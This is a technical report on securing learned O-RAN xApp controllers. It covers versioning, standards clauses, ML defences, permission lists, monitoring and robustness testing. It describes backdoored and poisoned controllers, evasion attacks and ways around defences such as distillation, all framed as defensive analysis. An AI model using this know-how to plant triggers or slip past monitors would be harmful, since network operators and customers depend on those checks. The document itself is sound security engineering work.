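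Rollback means returning to an earlier model when the current one misbehaves. EN 304 223 only recommends this: operators "should ensure that a known good state can be restored". For a controller, rollback should be a "shall" requirement with a time limit. The operator also has to keep the earlier model's input processing and action list, because combining old weights with new scaling would create an untested controller.

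Rollback also creates a risk, because every old model still has a valid signature. An intruder could reinstall one that the operator withdrew because it was easy to mislead. A rule that version numbers may only increase would prevent this, but it would also prevent legitimate rollback. The operator can instead keep a signed list of the versions it currently permits and remove a version when someone finds a fault in it. If no version on the list is safe, the xApp should switch to a simple fixed rule, such as equal shares for the three slices, until the operator approves another model.

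### When does retraining make a new version?

GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2022) requires software releases to have a unique identifier, version control and integrity protection. A specification could extend all three requirements to AI models, but it would have to define what counts as a release, because a model can change without anyone editing its code.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), from which ETSI's baseline derives, recommends that developers treat "major AI system updates" as new versions and test them again, but it does not define "major". If any change to the weights made a new version, a learner that updates every 500 milliseconds would produce 172,800 versions a day. How far the weights have moved is also a poor test, because a small change in one weight can reverse a decision near a boundary, and rearranging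 the network's internal units can move the weights a long way without changing any decision.

It helps to separate identification from testing. Each set of weights that controls the network can get its own hash and a line in the log at almost no cost. A full retest can then depend on events such as these:

- a new source of training data
- a change to the inputs, the action list or the reward
- a change in more than a fixed share of decisions on a reference set of network conditions

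Each retrained model must be compared with the last model that passed the full test. Suppose the limit is a change in 1% of decisions, and each retraining changes 0.9% compared with the previous model. No single retraining would require a test, but after ten the controller could differ from the tested one in up to 9% of its decisions. Even this comparison would miss a backdoor if the reference set does not contain its trigger, so a new data source should require a retest however few decisions change.

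ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a specification for continuous automated assessment, arguing that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that retrain and adapt. Automation would make frequent checks practical, but it can only repeat tests that someone has already written.

### What the general baseline says about testing

EN 304 223 has 13 principles in five phases, from design to the end of a system's life. ETSI adopted it in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. TS 104 223 and the British code have the same 13 principles, but their provisions on testing and updates differ in how binding they are.

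| Provision | Who | Duty | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 104 223, 5.2.5-1 | Developer | Make sure that every released model has been through security testing | shall |
| TS 104 223, 5.2.5-2 | Operator, with the developer's support | Test before deployment | shall |
| TS 104 223, 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | Use independent testers with relevant skills | should |
| TS 104 223, 5.2.5-3 | Developer | Share the findings with the operator | should |
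| TS 104 223, 5.2.3-3 | Both | Repeat evaluations on released models they intend to use | shall |
| British code, 11.2 | Developer | Test again after a major update | should |
| British code, 11.3 | Developer | Help the operator evaluate changes, for instance through early access | should |

The British code requires a developer to test what it releases but only recommends testing after an update. Whether a retrained model must be tested therefore depends on how a version is defined. If the model counts as an update rather than a release, the developer may skip the test and still conform.

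The baseline is more helpful on responsibility, whereas WG11's documents don't make clear who is responsible for training. ETSI defines a *developer* as anyone who creates or adapts a model, and a *system operator* as anyone who deploys or maintains one. A mobile operator that retrains a purchased xApp on its own network is therefore both, and has a developer's duties for what it changed. It may also be a *data custodian*, ETSI's term for whoever controls the data's permissions and integrity. An O-RAN specification could adopt these three roles unchanged.

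EN 304 223 has one sentence on resistance to attack, which requires developers and operators to "ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", as well as unexpected inputs and failures. It doesn't specify how strong an attack the system must withstand or what service it must maintain. A supplier could therefore test its xApp against a weak attack, see no harm and claim to conform. ETSI's companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, may make this requirement more specific, but according to WiredGov it was still in development when ETSI announced the standard. O-RAN would in any case have to set the limits for queue lengths and resource blocks, because a document that covers every kind of AI could hardly contain them.

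### Four defences on WG11's list

WG11 instead names techniques. Four are common enough in machine-learning research that their strengths and weaknesses are well understood, but none covers all the attacks on a learned controller.

| Technique | Evasion | Poisoning and backdoors | Model extraction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Helps within the limits used in training | Little help | No help | Longer training, often lower accuracy on ordinary inputs |
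| Differential privacy | Little help | Helps against very few false records | Hides individual records, not the model's behaviour | Lower accuracy, especially in rare situations |
| Defensive distillation | Helps against some attacks | Uncertain | No help | Training a second model |
| Ensemble | Helps if the models fail differently | Helps if each model sees different data | Little help | Several models to train and run |

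#### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the trainer searches for the most harmful small change to each input and teaches the model to answer correctly despite it. In symbols, the trainer looks for weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, f_θ is the model with weights θ, and L measures its error. The disturbance set Δ contains every change δ that the attacker may make. The inner part finds the worst change for each input, E averages the resulting errors over the training data, and the outer part adjusts the weights to minimize that average.

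The importance of Δ is easiest to see in a model simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose a controller gives the URLLC slice more blocks whenever this score is above zero, with both inputs scaled from 0 to 1:

score = 2 × queue − throughput − 0.2

With a queue of 0.5 and a throughput of 0.3, the score is 0.5 and the slice gets its blocks. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 would lower the queue and raise the throughput, reducing the score to 0.2, and the slice would still get its blocks. With a limit of 0.2, the score would fall to −0.1 and the slice would lose them. The claim that the controller resists attack is therefore true only for the smaller limit. A specification that requires "adversarial training" without stating the disturbance set guarantees almost nothing.

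For O-RAN, the disturbance set should match the false values an attacker can get past the other checks. If plausibility checks would let a cell with a true load of 90% report anything down to 75%, the set should include a load error of at least 15 percentage points. A single limit for all KPMs makes little sense when some are easier to falsify than others.

A neural network has no such simple formula for the worst change, so the trainer usually approximates it by moving the input several small steps in the direction that increases the error. With ten steps per input, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation, though the finished model runs as fast as before. If the search is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks, and a test that uses the same search will not reveal this. Reinforcement learning is harder still because there is no correct answer y for each report.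 A false report can lead to a decision whose harm appears many time steps later, so the trainer has to search for harmful sequences of changes.

Balakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing O-RAN Security*, tried a defence of this family on an xApp that decides which cell should serve each phone. They used reinforcement learning to train its model, a graph neural network that represents cells and phones as linked points. When they attacked the xApp with bounded noise, including interference on the radio link, a robustly trained version gave users better coverage than an undefended one. The trial is important because its target is a controller, not a classifier. It supports training against disturbances as a useful option, but only for the kinds and amounts of noise that the researchers chose.

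#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. For training, the result is the finished model. The parameter that sets this limit is also called ε, but it is unrelated to the limit on an attacker's disturbance. If someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular record was in the training data, examining the model can raise that probability to at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε).

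| ε | Largest change in probability from one record | Highest justified belief that the record was used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |

At ε = 5, differential privacy guarantees almost no privacy, yet a supplier could truthfully say that its model uses it. The requirement should therefore set a maximum ε and define a record. A phone that appears in a report every 250 milliseconds contributes 14,400 records in an hour, and hiding any one of them does little to hide the phone. For privacy, the protected unit should be everything that one phone contributed.

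The technique gives some protection against poisoning because it limits the influence of each record. This protection weakens quickly as the number of false records grows. For 100 records the factor is e^(100ε), which is already about 22,000 when ε is 0.1. The technique does not address evasion, which does not alter the training data. It also tends to reduce accuracy most in rare situations, since the noise that hides one record can also hide a pattern with few examples. For a URLLC slice, those situations may be the emergencies that matter most.

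#### Distillation

Suppliers often use distillation to make a model smaller, which has no particular connection with security. *Defensive distillation*, in which a *student* model learns from the outputs of a *teacher* model, is meant to make evasion harder. WG11's item is the single word "distillation", which could mean either.

A classifier first computes a raw score z for each possible answer and then converts the scores into probabilities:

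pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

At a temperature T of 1, scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At T = 20, the same scores give 36.7%, 33.2% and 30.1%. In defensive distillation, the teacher and student models both train at a high temperature. To express 86.7% confidence at T = 20, the student has to produce scores of 80, 40 and 0. The supplier then runs the student at T = 1, where those scores give almost complete certainty. A small change to the input barely changes the probabilities, so their gradient gives an attacker no useful direction.

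Attackers can still make the model give wrong answers, however. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), Carlini and Wagner demonstrated this with attacks that used the raw scores instead of the final probabilities and succeeded against both distilled and ordinary networks. An attacker can also get around the defence by using the gradient of a substitute model.

Chiejina and colleagues nevertheless reported good results in 2024, when they used distillation to defend the interference xApp against their own attack. According to *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026), distillation mitigated the attack with an accuracy of over 90%. Given the 2017 result, it would be unwise to rely on that figure unless the defence also withstands an attacker who knows about the distillation and targets the raw scores.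 Gajjar and colleagues' black-box attack on the same xApp still worked against two common defences, which is another reason for caution.

#### Ensembles, and what they cost in energy

An ensemble often decides by majority vote. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. An attack removes that independence because changes that mislead one model often mislead others, as Gajjar and colleagues showed with their substitute models. If a disturbance fools all three, the vote is no better than a single model.

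Ensembles are a better-justified defence against poisoning if each model trains on different data. Losada and colleagues measured the performance and energy use of one such method, *deep partition aggregation*, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2021.

1. The trainer computes a hash of each training sample and uses it to assign the sample to one of k partitions.
2. A separate model trains on each partition.
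3. For each new input, the models vote.

Adding one false sample can affect only one partition, and therefore only one vote. Suppose 15 models vote 11 to 4. Three false samples in different partitions could at worst change the result to 8 to 7, which leaves the answer the same, but four could reverse it.

Losada and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They used no network data, so their results don't show how well the method would protect an xApp. They poisoned between 5% and 40% of the training images. Besides accuracy, they measured *targeted misclassification*, the share of the attacked images that a model classifies correctly after clean training but wrongly after poisoned training.

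| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| 15 partitions, all poisoning rates | Accuracy around 80% |
| 15 partitions, up to 15% poisoned | Targeted misclassification below 1% |
| 15 partitions, 40% poisoned | Targeted misclassification of 28% |
| 500 partitions, 5% poisoned | Accuracy around 50% |
| 500 partitions compared with 15, 5% poisoned | Over 200 watt-hours more energy, an increase of over 10% |

The defence did far better than its mathematical guarantee. Even 5% poisoning means 2,500 false images, which would reach all 15 partitions, while the guarantee in the example covers three. The good results at up to 15% poisoning are therefore evidence only about the attack tested, and a cleverer attacker might do better. Accuracy fell with 500 partitions because each model then trained on only about 100 images.

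The energy result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Losada and colleagues compared two versions of the defence, one of which was too inaccurate to use. They gave no energy figure for an undefended model, so the study shows how much energy extra partitions add but not how much the defence adds overall. The two figures together suggest that each run used around 2 kilowatt-hours. Training 33 times as many models increased energy use by only a little over a tenth because each model had much less data. The share of poisoned data made no clear difference.

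For an xApp, running the ensemble is probably a bigger concern than training it. All fifteen models must produce an output before each vote, and Losada and colleagues did not study O-RAN's time limits, though they note that few defences are fast enough. The small networks in slice-sharing xApps might be fast enough, but their outputs are hard to combine by voting. Suppose three models divide 50 blocks among eMBB, URLLC and mMTC as 30/10/10, 10/30/10 and 10/10/30. No division has a majority, and taking the median for each slice gives 10/10/10, which leaves 20 blocks unused while customers wait. Partitioning also needs care in reinforcement learning, because scattering single observations among partitions breaks up the sequences from which the model learns.

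One defence on the list may also create the need for another. Losada and colleagues warn that a defence's pattern of energy use could reveal its presence and help an attacker choose a different method. They recommend designing networks to mask energy consumption, which corresponds to WG11's separate item on hiding energy use and timing.

### Technique or result?

There are good reasons for a specification to name techniques. An auditor can check training records in an afternoon, without a radio laboratory or an attack team. A small supplier knows what to do, and a standards body can write the clause before anyone has agreed on a test. The case is very strong for protecting files, because signature methods are mature and using them gives nearly the desired result, which is that the platform rejects altered files.

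Requiring a particular technique is a much less reliable way to get the desired result when the model is under attack. If a standards body had required defensive distillation in 2016, it would have had to withdraw the clause a year later. Standards rarely change that fast, so suppliers would have gone on paying for a defence that attackers could get round. A clause that states the required result can stay the same while suppliers change defences. It also lets them use simple measures that a list of machine-learning techniques would leave out, such as a minimum share of resources for each slice.

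A result clause also has weaknesses, because it needs a test, and the test covers only the attacks and network conditions its writers thought of. Suppliers may tune their products to pass the test. The result may also differ between a quiet rural cell and a crowded station.

The example below shows both kinds of clause for WG11's item on adversarial training. Its numbers are illustrative, and the right values depend on how a tester measures the service.

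| | Clause that prescribes a technique | Clause that prescribes a result |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The supplier shall train the model on disturbed inputs, with changes of up to 15 percentage points in load and 20% in queue length, found by a search of at least ten steps per input. | While an attacker changes reported load by up to 15 percentage points and queue length by up to 20%, the controller shall meet each slice's service target in at least 95% of reporting periods. |
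| Evidence | Training code, settings and logs | Measurements from a test network |
| Who can check it | An auditor with access to the supplier's records | A laboratory with the xApp and a suitable test network |
| After retraining | The auditor checks new records | The laboratory repeats the test |
| Main way to conform without being secure | Train as required, but end with a model that still fails | Tune the model to the test conditions |

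Suppose one supplier trains its xApp exactly as the technique clause requires, but the model still starves the URLLC slice in one common traffic pattern. Another supplier uses ordinary training and adds a hard rule that every slice with waiting data gets at least ten blocks. Only the first xApp conforms to the technique clause, but it could well be that only the second conforms to the result clause. Customers would prefer the second xApp, and its hard rule would also limit the damage from a backdoor like Lacava and colleagues'.

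Requirements on test results alone also cannot rule out backdoors, since a poisoned model could pass every test that lacks the trigger. A specification therefore has to prescribe process as well, through signed records, an independent rebuild of the model where the risk justifies it, and limits on the commands any model may issue.

Until O-RAN agrees on a test, WG11 could keep its list of techniques as a temporary requirement, provided that each technique has stated limits, a named responsible party and a date on which the clause expires unless WG11 renews it. Once a test exists, the list would fit better in an informative annex, where suppliers could still use it for ideas but nobody could present the use of a technique as proof that a controller is robust.

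## When should an xApp be trusted?

An operator should trust an xApp only as far as the platform can limit and undo what it does. O-RAN's specifications let the operator establish who supplied an xApp, whether anyone has changed the package, and which running copy is requesting access. These checks don't show that the xApp will make good decisions, and the backdoored xApp that Lacava and colleagues built would pass them all. Narrow permissions and limits on commands could contain it, but the specifications define these much less precisely.

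### From the supplier to the live network

The table shows the steps in an xApp's life cycle under ETSI's 2025 edition of the security requirements. WG11 has since revised its own text, so some steps may now be stricter.

| Step | What ETSI requires | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The supplier certifies and signs the package | The package came from the holder of the supplier's key, and nobody has changed it since |
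| Onboarding | The management layer verifies the signature; the operator tests for known vulnerabilities and adds its own signature | The operator accepted this package after looking for known flaws |
| Start-up | The O-Cloud verifies both signatures | The software that starts is the software the operator accepted |
| Registration | The RIC checks a starting credential, assigns a unique identifier and obtains a certificate that contains it | This running copy held the credential and has its own private key |
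| Authorisation | The RIC uses OAuth 2.0, a standard way to issue tokens that grant specific rights | The operator's rules allow this identity to use this service |
| Data and control | Only authorised xApps may use the Shared Data Layer or send control requests | The xApp is entitled to make the request |
| Update | The new version goes through the same checks as a new package | The same as at delivery, onboarding and start-up |
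| Removal | The operator revokes certificates, tokens and identifiers and writes a report | The old xApp can no longer authenticate |

A valid signature proves an xApp's origin and integrity, but not that it will behave well. ETSI's examples of certification tests are vulnerability scanning, static and dynamic testing, and penetration testing. These mainly check for software flaws, so they may not catch a model that gives resource blocks to the wrong slice while running on software that has no flaws.

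The signature checks at onboarding and start-up guard against different attackers. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's threat model has one entry for an attacker in the management layer who changes a package before onboarding, and another for an attacker in the O-Cloud who changes the image as it starts. The management layer performs the onboarding check, so an attacker there might change the package after the check. The O-Cloud would still reject the changed package at start-up unless the attacker could also use the operator's signing key, which is a good reason to keep that key outside the management layer.

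Registration gives the running xApp an identity. It works as follows.

1. The management layer gives the xApp the RIC's address, a root certificate for recognising the RIC, and a starting credential such as an OAuth token.
2. The xApp opens a TLS connection and checks the RIC's certificate.
3. The xApp generates a pair of keys and sends the RIC a certificate request together with the credential.
4. The RIC validates the credential, confirms that the xApp holds the private key, and generates the identifier.
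5. The operator's certificate authority issues a certificate containing the identifier, and the RIC passes it to the xApp.

The first step is the weakest, because anyone who steals the credential could register their own program. The procedure sets no lifetime for the credential, so a specification should limit it to one registration within a few minutes. The certificate is tied to a key rather than to code, so an intruder who takes over the xApp after registration can use its certificate and all its permissions.

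ETSI is less strict about how much access an authorised xApp gets. It says, "as a guideline", that an xApp should have only the permissions it needs. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's 2026 security update lists least-privilege authorisation among the mandatory API requirements, so WG11 appears to have strengthened this point. ETSI requires authorisation for control requests "for a specific scope", such as the base-station units an xApp may control and the functions it may use on them. Neither example limits the values an xApp may set, so an xApp with permission to divide a cell's blocks could give a slice 3 blocks or 30.

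ETSI requires the Near-RT RIC to check that policies arriving over A1 and data arriving over E2 have valid values and don't arrive too fast, but its requirements for the Near-RT RIC include no matching check on the commands an xApp sends out. For the time-critical APIs, ETSI's summary of controls gives a method for authentication but none for authorisation, so each RIC supplier may enforce the permission to send commands in its own way.

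Updates and removal have smaller gaps. Protection against reinstalling an old, vulnerable version is recommended ("should") but not required. ETSI's clause on removal covers the xApp's credentials but doesn't mention rules that the xApp has installed in a base station through the POLICY service. Those rules could stay in force after the xApp is removed, so the operator should delete them and any remaining subscriptions before closing the removal report.

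rApps follow the same package rules. They also need authentication and authorisation on R1, although ETSI's edition is inconsistent about encryption there: one clause says the platform "may" support TLS and another says R1 "shall".

### Why xApps on one RIC endanger one another

xApps share a database, a messaging system, computing power and the network itself, and one xApp can harm another through any of them.

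Gajjar and colleagues' malicious application went through the database. ETSI requires an xApp to be authorised before it uses the Shared Data Layer, whose services include fetching and storing data. If the operator lets an xApp store its own results without restricting which records it can write, the xApp may also be able to overwrite the URLLC queue length. Only the platform component that receives reports over E2 should have write access to measurements.

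WG11 recommends dividing xApps into security zones according to the threat each one poses, with authentication and authorisation for any communication between zones. This helps only if the xApps are actually isolated from each other. *Covert Communication Channels in the O-RAN SC Near-Real Time RIC* (Balint, Thimmaraju and Schmid) found that they were not in the O-RAN Software Community's open-source reference RIC. Commercial RICs may isolate xApps better, but an operator should test the isolation on its own platform before relying on it.

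An xApp can also slow other xApps by using up processor time or memory. Under ETSI's requirements, the application compares its own resource use with its quota and sends an alarm if the two don't match. This catches accidental overuse, such as a memory leak, but a malicious xApp may not send the alarm. The O-Cloud should therefore measure and cap each xApp's use. A cap matters most for controllers with short deadlines, since an answer that arrives 50 milliseconds late may be as useless as a wrong one.

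xApps can conflict even when none of them is malicious. In a *direct* conflict, two xApps set the same parameter to different values, and the platform can detect this by comparing their commands. In an *indirect* conflict, they set different parameters that affect the same result. Suppose the slice-sharing xApp takes blocks from eMBB, and a traffic steering xApp responds to the slower service by moving eMBB phones to another cell. The slice now needs fewer blocks and its service improves, so the steering xApp moves the phones back and the cycle starts again, although every decision would look reasonable in the log of the xApp that made it.

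A malicious xApp could cause such a conflict deliberately. If it had permission only to steer phones, it could still crowd eMBB phones into one cell until the slice-sharing xApp took blocks away from URLLC, without touching the slice settings itself. ETSI's edition mentions a conflict mitigation function that gives xApps guidance before they act, but its security clause only restricts who may ask for guidance and does not require xApps to ask for it or follow it.

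### A permission list for the slice-sharing xApp

A useful permission list specifies individual measurements and values. The numbers in the list below, for the slice-sharing xApp, are illustrative, and an operator would set them from its own service targets.

| Subject | Permission |
|---|---|
| Measurements | Read throughput, queue length and packets sent for the three slices in one cell |
| Stored data | Read and write its own working data, with no write access to measurements or other xApps' data |
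| Base station | One named O-DU |
| E2 services | REPORT and CONTROL |
| Parameter | The number of blocks for each slice |
| Range | At least 10 blocks for eMBB, 10 for URLLC and 5 for mMTC, with a total of exactly 50 |
| Rate of change | No slice loses more than 5 blocks in any second |
| Duration | The authorisation expires after 10 minutes unless the platform renews it |

The list leaves out POLICY, whose rules could remain in force after the xApp's authorisation ends, and INSERT, which would make the base station wait for the xApp. The minimum shares reserve 25 blocks, so the xApp controls only the other 25.

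The platform has to enforce the range and rate limits outside the xApp, after the model decides and before the command reaches the O-DU. It should reject a division outside the range and keep the current one. If a division is within the range but changes too fast, the platform can scale all the changes by the same factor. For example, a request to change from 30/10/10 to 10/30/10 would take 20 blocks from eMBB. Scaling each change to a quarter gives 25/15/10 in the first second, which still adds up to 50, and the full change takes four seconds.

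Lacava and colleagues' backdoor requested three eMBB blocks, so the platform would have rejected the command. An attacker who knew the limits would train the model to request 10 instead, which would still do harm, but less of it and more slowly. Throughput in the experiment fell roughly in proportion to the number of blocks, so a drop from 30 blocks to 10 would cut the phone's throughput by about two thirds, compared with 87% in the experiment, and would take four seconds.

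These limits also slow legitimate changes. If a burst of urgent traffic means that URLLC needs 30 blocks instead of 10, it can gain at most 10 a second, five from each of the other slices. The change takes two seconds, four times the delay target in Barker and colleagues' experiment. An operator could allow faster changes in URLLC's favour, but an attacker could then use that exception to take blocks from eMBB faster.

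The next table applies lists of this kind to the demonstrated attacks, assuming that every xApp on the RIC has one.

| Attack | Effect of the permission lists |
|---|---|
| A neighbour alters stored measurements (Gajjar and colleagues) | Stopped, because the neighbour has no write access to them |
| A neighbour copies the model (Gajjar and colleagues) | Stopped if the neighbour cannot read or infer both the inputs and the decisions |
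| A trigger made of phone count and power (Lacava and colleagues) | Stopped, because the xApp does not receive those figures |
| A trigger made of negative throughput (Lacava and colleagues) | Not stopped, although a check on input values would reject it |
| A cell falsifies its own reports (Aizikovich and colleagues) | Not stopped, because the reports arrive by the permitted route |
| A phone misleads a classifier (Habler and colleagues) | Not stopped |

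An xApp's permission list mainly protects other xApps. Even with a perfect list, the slice-sharing xApp could receive false inputs from another xApp that is poorly restricted, so an operator gains little by writing careful lists for only the applications it considers important. An attacker could also build a new trigger from the three permitted measurements, but the range and rate limits would still apply.

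O-RAN already has a place for part of such a list. The package includes an application descriptor that can contain permissions and filtering rules, and ETSI requires the O-Cloud to use them to control who can reach the application and what it can do. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's threat model covers descriptors with missing rules and attackers who change the rules. A supplier could also request more permissions than the application needs. The operator should therefore treat the supplier's descriptor as a request and write the final permissions itself, including the limits on blocks, which a descriptor made for computing platforms would not normally contain.

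### Zero trust, and how finely it applies

*Zero trust* means that being inside the network is not enough to give a user or program access. WG11 bases its approach on guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, which calls for securing all communication everywhere, granting access one session at a time with only the necessary rights, and monitoring every resource. O-RAN's zero trust is still at an early stage. WG11 measures its progress against a maturity model from CISA and is aiming for "Initial", the second of four levels.

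WG11 began looking for gaps in 2024. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's 2026 update, it strengthened the requirements for least privilege, data and model protection, and application packages in 2025, and added an expiry time to authorisation decisions. It acknowledges that further specifications are needed for:

- backups
- network segmentation and its monitoring
- supply chain protection
- the data operators need for their inventories
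- the interface to hardware accelerators in the O-Cloud

The most important protections for xApps are supply chain security, which helps keep malicious xApps off the platform, and segmentation, which isolates them from other xApps if they get in.

An expiry time limits how long an attacker can use a stolen token, but an xApp can make many decisions before then. One that acts every 250 milliseconds makes 2,400 decisions in ten minutes, and the token is equally valid for all of them, whether URLLC is idle or overloaded.

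Katsis, Karim and Bertino (2025), in *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks*, argue that this is too coarse. They credit 3GPP and the O-RAN ALLIANCE with sound basic protections but find no trust model that adapts as threats change. They also identify gaps in how operators procure and onboard xApps, rApps and models, and in how precisely the rules define what these may do. They write that zero trust in O-RAN has to be "RAN-aware and enforceable at RAN timescales". They propose detailed policies that depend on past events and change with conditions. The RICs would enforce these policies, and the management layer would coordinate. The work is a survey and position paper and does not measure how well such policies work.

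For the slice-sharing xApp, such a policy might read "The xApp may reduce mMTC below 10 blocks only if the slice's queue has been empty for five seconds." The RIC has to store five seconds of queue lengths, but the check is a simple comparison and should fit even in a 10-millisecond loop. Asking a central policy server before every command could easily take longer than that. The management layer should therefore write the policy and send it to the RIC, which enforces a local copy. But policy changes take time to reach the RIC. If a change takes one second, a controller with a 10-millisecond loop makes 100 decisions under the old policy.

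Katsis and colleagues also criticise an earlier survey for omitting reproducible builds, benchmark datasets and training records from the pre-deployment checks on models. An operator would learn more about a model's behaviour from these than from a signature, though they can't replace limits during operation.

### Watching the xApp while it runs

Most of the monitoring in the specifications is meant to detect signs of intrusion or overload. ETSI requires a security log for each xApp and has the management layer set a baseline configuration for each application and regularly compare it with the current one. WG11's newer requirements add alarms for abnormal resource use and counters for attacks on authentication. An xApp that uses valid commands to starve a slice of resources, while using a normal amount of memory itself, would probably trigger none of these.

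A behaviour monitor needs to compare the xApp's decisions with what happens to the slices. It should raise an alarm if, over several seconds, the xApp repeatedly takes blocks from a slice that was using nearly all of them and gives them to one that leaves them idle. A single such decision may be a bad prediction. Throughput alone is a poor guide, because it also falls when customers finish their downloads. The monitor should take its data from a source the xApp cannot change. It should also count how often the platform rejects the xApp's commands, since a correctly configured model should rarely produce a forbidden division of blocks.

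When the monitor raises an alarm, the RIC needs something to switch to. A simple rule-based controller can give each slice its minimum and share the remaining 25 blocks in proportion to the queues:

blocks for slice i = minimumᵢ + 25 × queueᵢ ÷ (sum of all queues)

With queues of 3, 1 and 1 megabytes, eMBB gets 10 + 15 = 25 blocks, URLLC gets 10 + 5 = 15, and mMTC gets 5 + 5 = 10. If all the queues are empty, the controller uses fixed shares. This rule has no hidden behaviour, and an engineer can check it by hand. A good learned controller will usually perform better, which is why an operator would buy one.

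However, the queue rule relies on the same queue reports as the xApp, so an attacker who falsifies a cell's reports can mislead the rule too. The operator therefore needs to be able to fall back to the queue rule when it suspects the model and to fixed shares when it suspects the data. If it can't tell which is at fault, fixed shares are safer.

The RIC should first stop accepting the xApp's commands, then apply the fallback, delete any rules the xApp has installed, and save its recent inputs and outputs for investigation. The xApp should return only with the operator's approval. If it returned automatically, an attacker could switch the cell back and forth by starting and stopping false reports. An attacker who can trigger the alarm can still keep the cell on the simpler controller, but that does much less harm than letting the attacker choose the division.

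### Do runtime checks fit within the deadline?

Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant measurement in *Toward a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*. They divided threats during operation into attacks on messages, data and control logic, and built a defence against each.

- An inspection module checks whether E2 messages have the right structure and whether their contents make sense.
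- A detector for false measurements uses an LSTM, a neural network that learns how values normally change over time.
- An attestation mechanism sends each xApp a challenge during operation, which the xApp has to answer with a hash.

The researchers tested the defences on FlexRIC, an open-source Near-RT RIC, connected to a commercial network emulator. They report effective detection with less than 80 milliseconds of overhead for 500 phones, and conclude that the defences can operate within near-real-time limits. That depends on the controller, because the limits range from 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The table assumes the worst case, in which the full 80 milliseconds delays every decision.

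| Time allowed for one decision | Share used by the checks | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 800% | None |
| 100 ms | 80% | 20 ms |
| 250 ms | 32% | 170 ms |
| 500 ms | 16% | 420 ms |
| 1 second | 8% | 920 ms |

A slice-sharing xApp that acts every 250 or 500 milliseconds would probably have time for these checks. At 100 milliseconds, the model and the messages would have to share the time left after the checks, and at 10 milliseconds the checks are impossible in this form. Scale is also a concern, since one Near-RT RIC can serve many base stations. If the overhead grew in proportion to the number of phones, 5,000 phones could add up to 800 milliseconds. It may well grow more slowly, but we can't tell from a single figure for 500 phones.

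The range and rate limits are simple comparisons that can run on each command before it is sent. The detector and the attestation are slower, so they can finish afterward and trigger the fallback if they find a problem. In a 10-millisecond loop, a bad decision might stay in effect for about eight cycles, which seems acceptable as long as the limits prevent serious harm in the meantime.

A correct attestation response is evidence that the xApp's code still matches a reference copy, but like a signature, it can't reveal a backdoor that was already there. The measurement detector is a learned model, so it may share MARRS's weakness against an attacker who knows how it works. Combining the three defences makes sense because each has different weaknesses, but the limits on commands are still needed for attacks that get past all three.

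### Would strict vetting shut out small suppliers?

Strict vetting could undermine the wider choice of suppliers that O-RAN offers, because much of its cost is the same for every supplier. If vetting an xApp costs €100,000, a company with 40 customers spends €2,500 per customer, while one with two customers spends €50,000. The small company may stay out of the market, leaving the operator still dependent on a few large suppliers.

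ETSI's rules could multiply the expense of vetting, because every operator has to test the package for known vulnerabilities. Ten operators that buy the same xApp would each test it and might send the supplier ten different reports. They could share their results for the same version, or accept a common certificate, and repeat only the tests that depend on their own networks. Vetting also delays urgent repairs, since updates must pass the same checks as new packages. An operator could let a security fix run under tighter limits while the remaining tests finish.

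The best answer to the objection is to match the vetting to the xApp's permissions. An xApp that only reads and displays measurements needs a signature, a vulnerability scan and restricted access to data. One that controls a single cell within firm limits also needs its decisions tested. The operator can reserve the most expensive checks, such as rebuilding the model or reviewing the source code, for xApps that control hundreds of cells or need unusually broad permissions. A small supplier could then start with a narrow product and go through the more expensive checks as its sales grow.

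Limits built into the platform also reduce what a supplier has to prove. If the RIC guarantees every slice a minimum share, suppliers don't need to show that their models could never push a slice below that minimum. The RIC's manufacturer builds the mechanism once, and it works for every xApp.

Even light vetting still burdens a company with one product and three engineers more than it does Ericsson or Nokia. A RIC supplier that also sells xApps could use permissions to exclude competitors by giving its own products broader access. The operator should therefore decide the permissions itself, publish the criteria, and apply the same limits to all xApps, including the RIC supplier's.

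## How could a robustness test for a learned controller be written?

O-RAN's security tests follow a fixed format, and a robustness test could use it almost unchanged. Three entries need much more care than in a protocol test: how far the attacker may alter the inputs, what level of service customers must still receive, and how many runs are needed to support a claim. A controller that passes has withstood the attacks in the test, but a different attack might still defeat it.

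### A test case for the slice-sharing xApp

The test cases in ETSI's *O-RAN Security Test Specifications* (2025), an edition of WG11's test document, have similar headings: the requirement, the threat, the device under test, the purpose, the setup, the procedure, the expected results and the form of evidence. The tester evaluates one device or system at a time and may simulate everything around it. A robustness test would fit the document's scope, because one of its stated aims is to emulate attacks and measure their effect on service. However, the document has a heading for data poisoning with no test under it.

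Most existing tests have a definite answer. To test SSH, a protocol for logging in to equipment, the tester lists the algorithms a device offers and compares them with the permitted ones. In CCI Testbed's *Security Testing*, a laboratory guide to testing O-RAN equipment, a device fails if it supports any forbidden algorithm or lacks a required one. A slice-sharing xApp has no list of correct decisions, because several ways of dividing a cell may serve customers equally well, so the tester has to measure the service that results.

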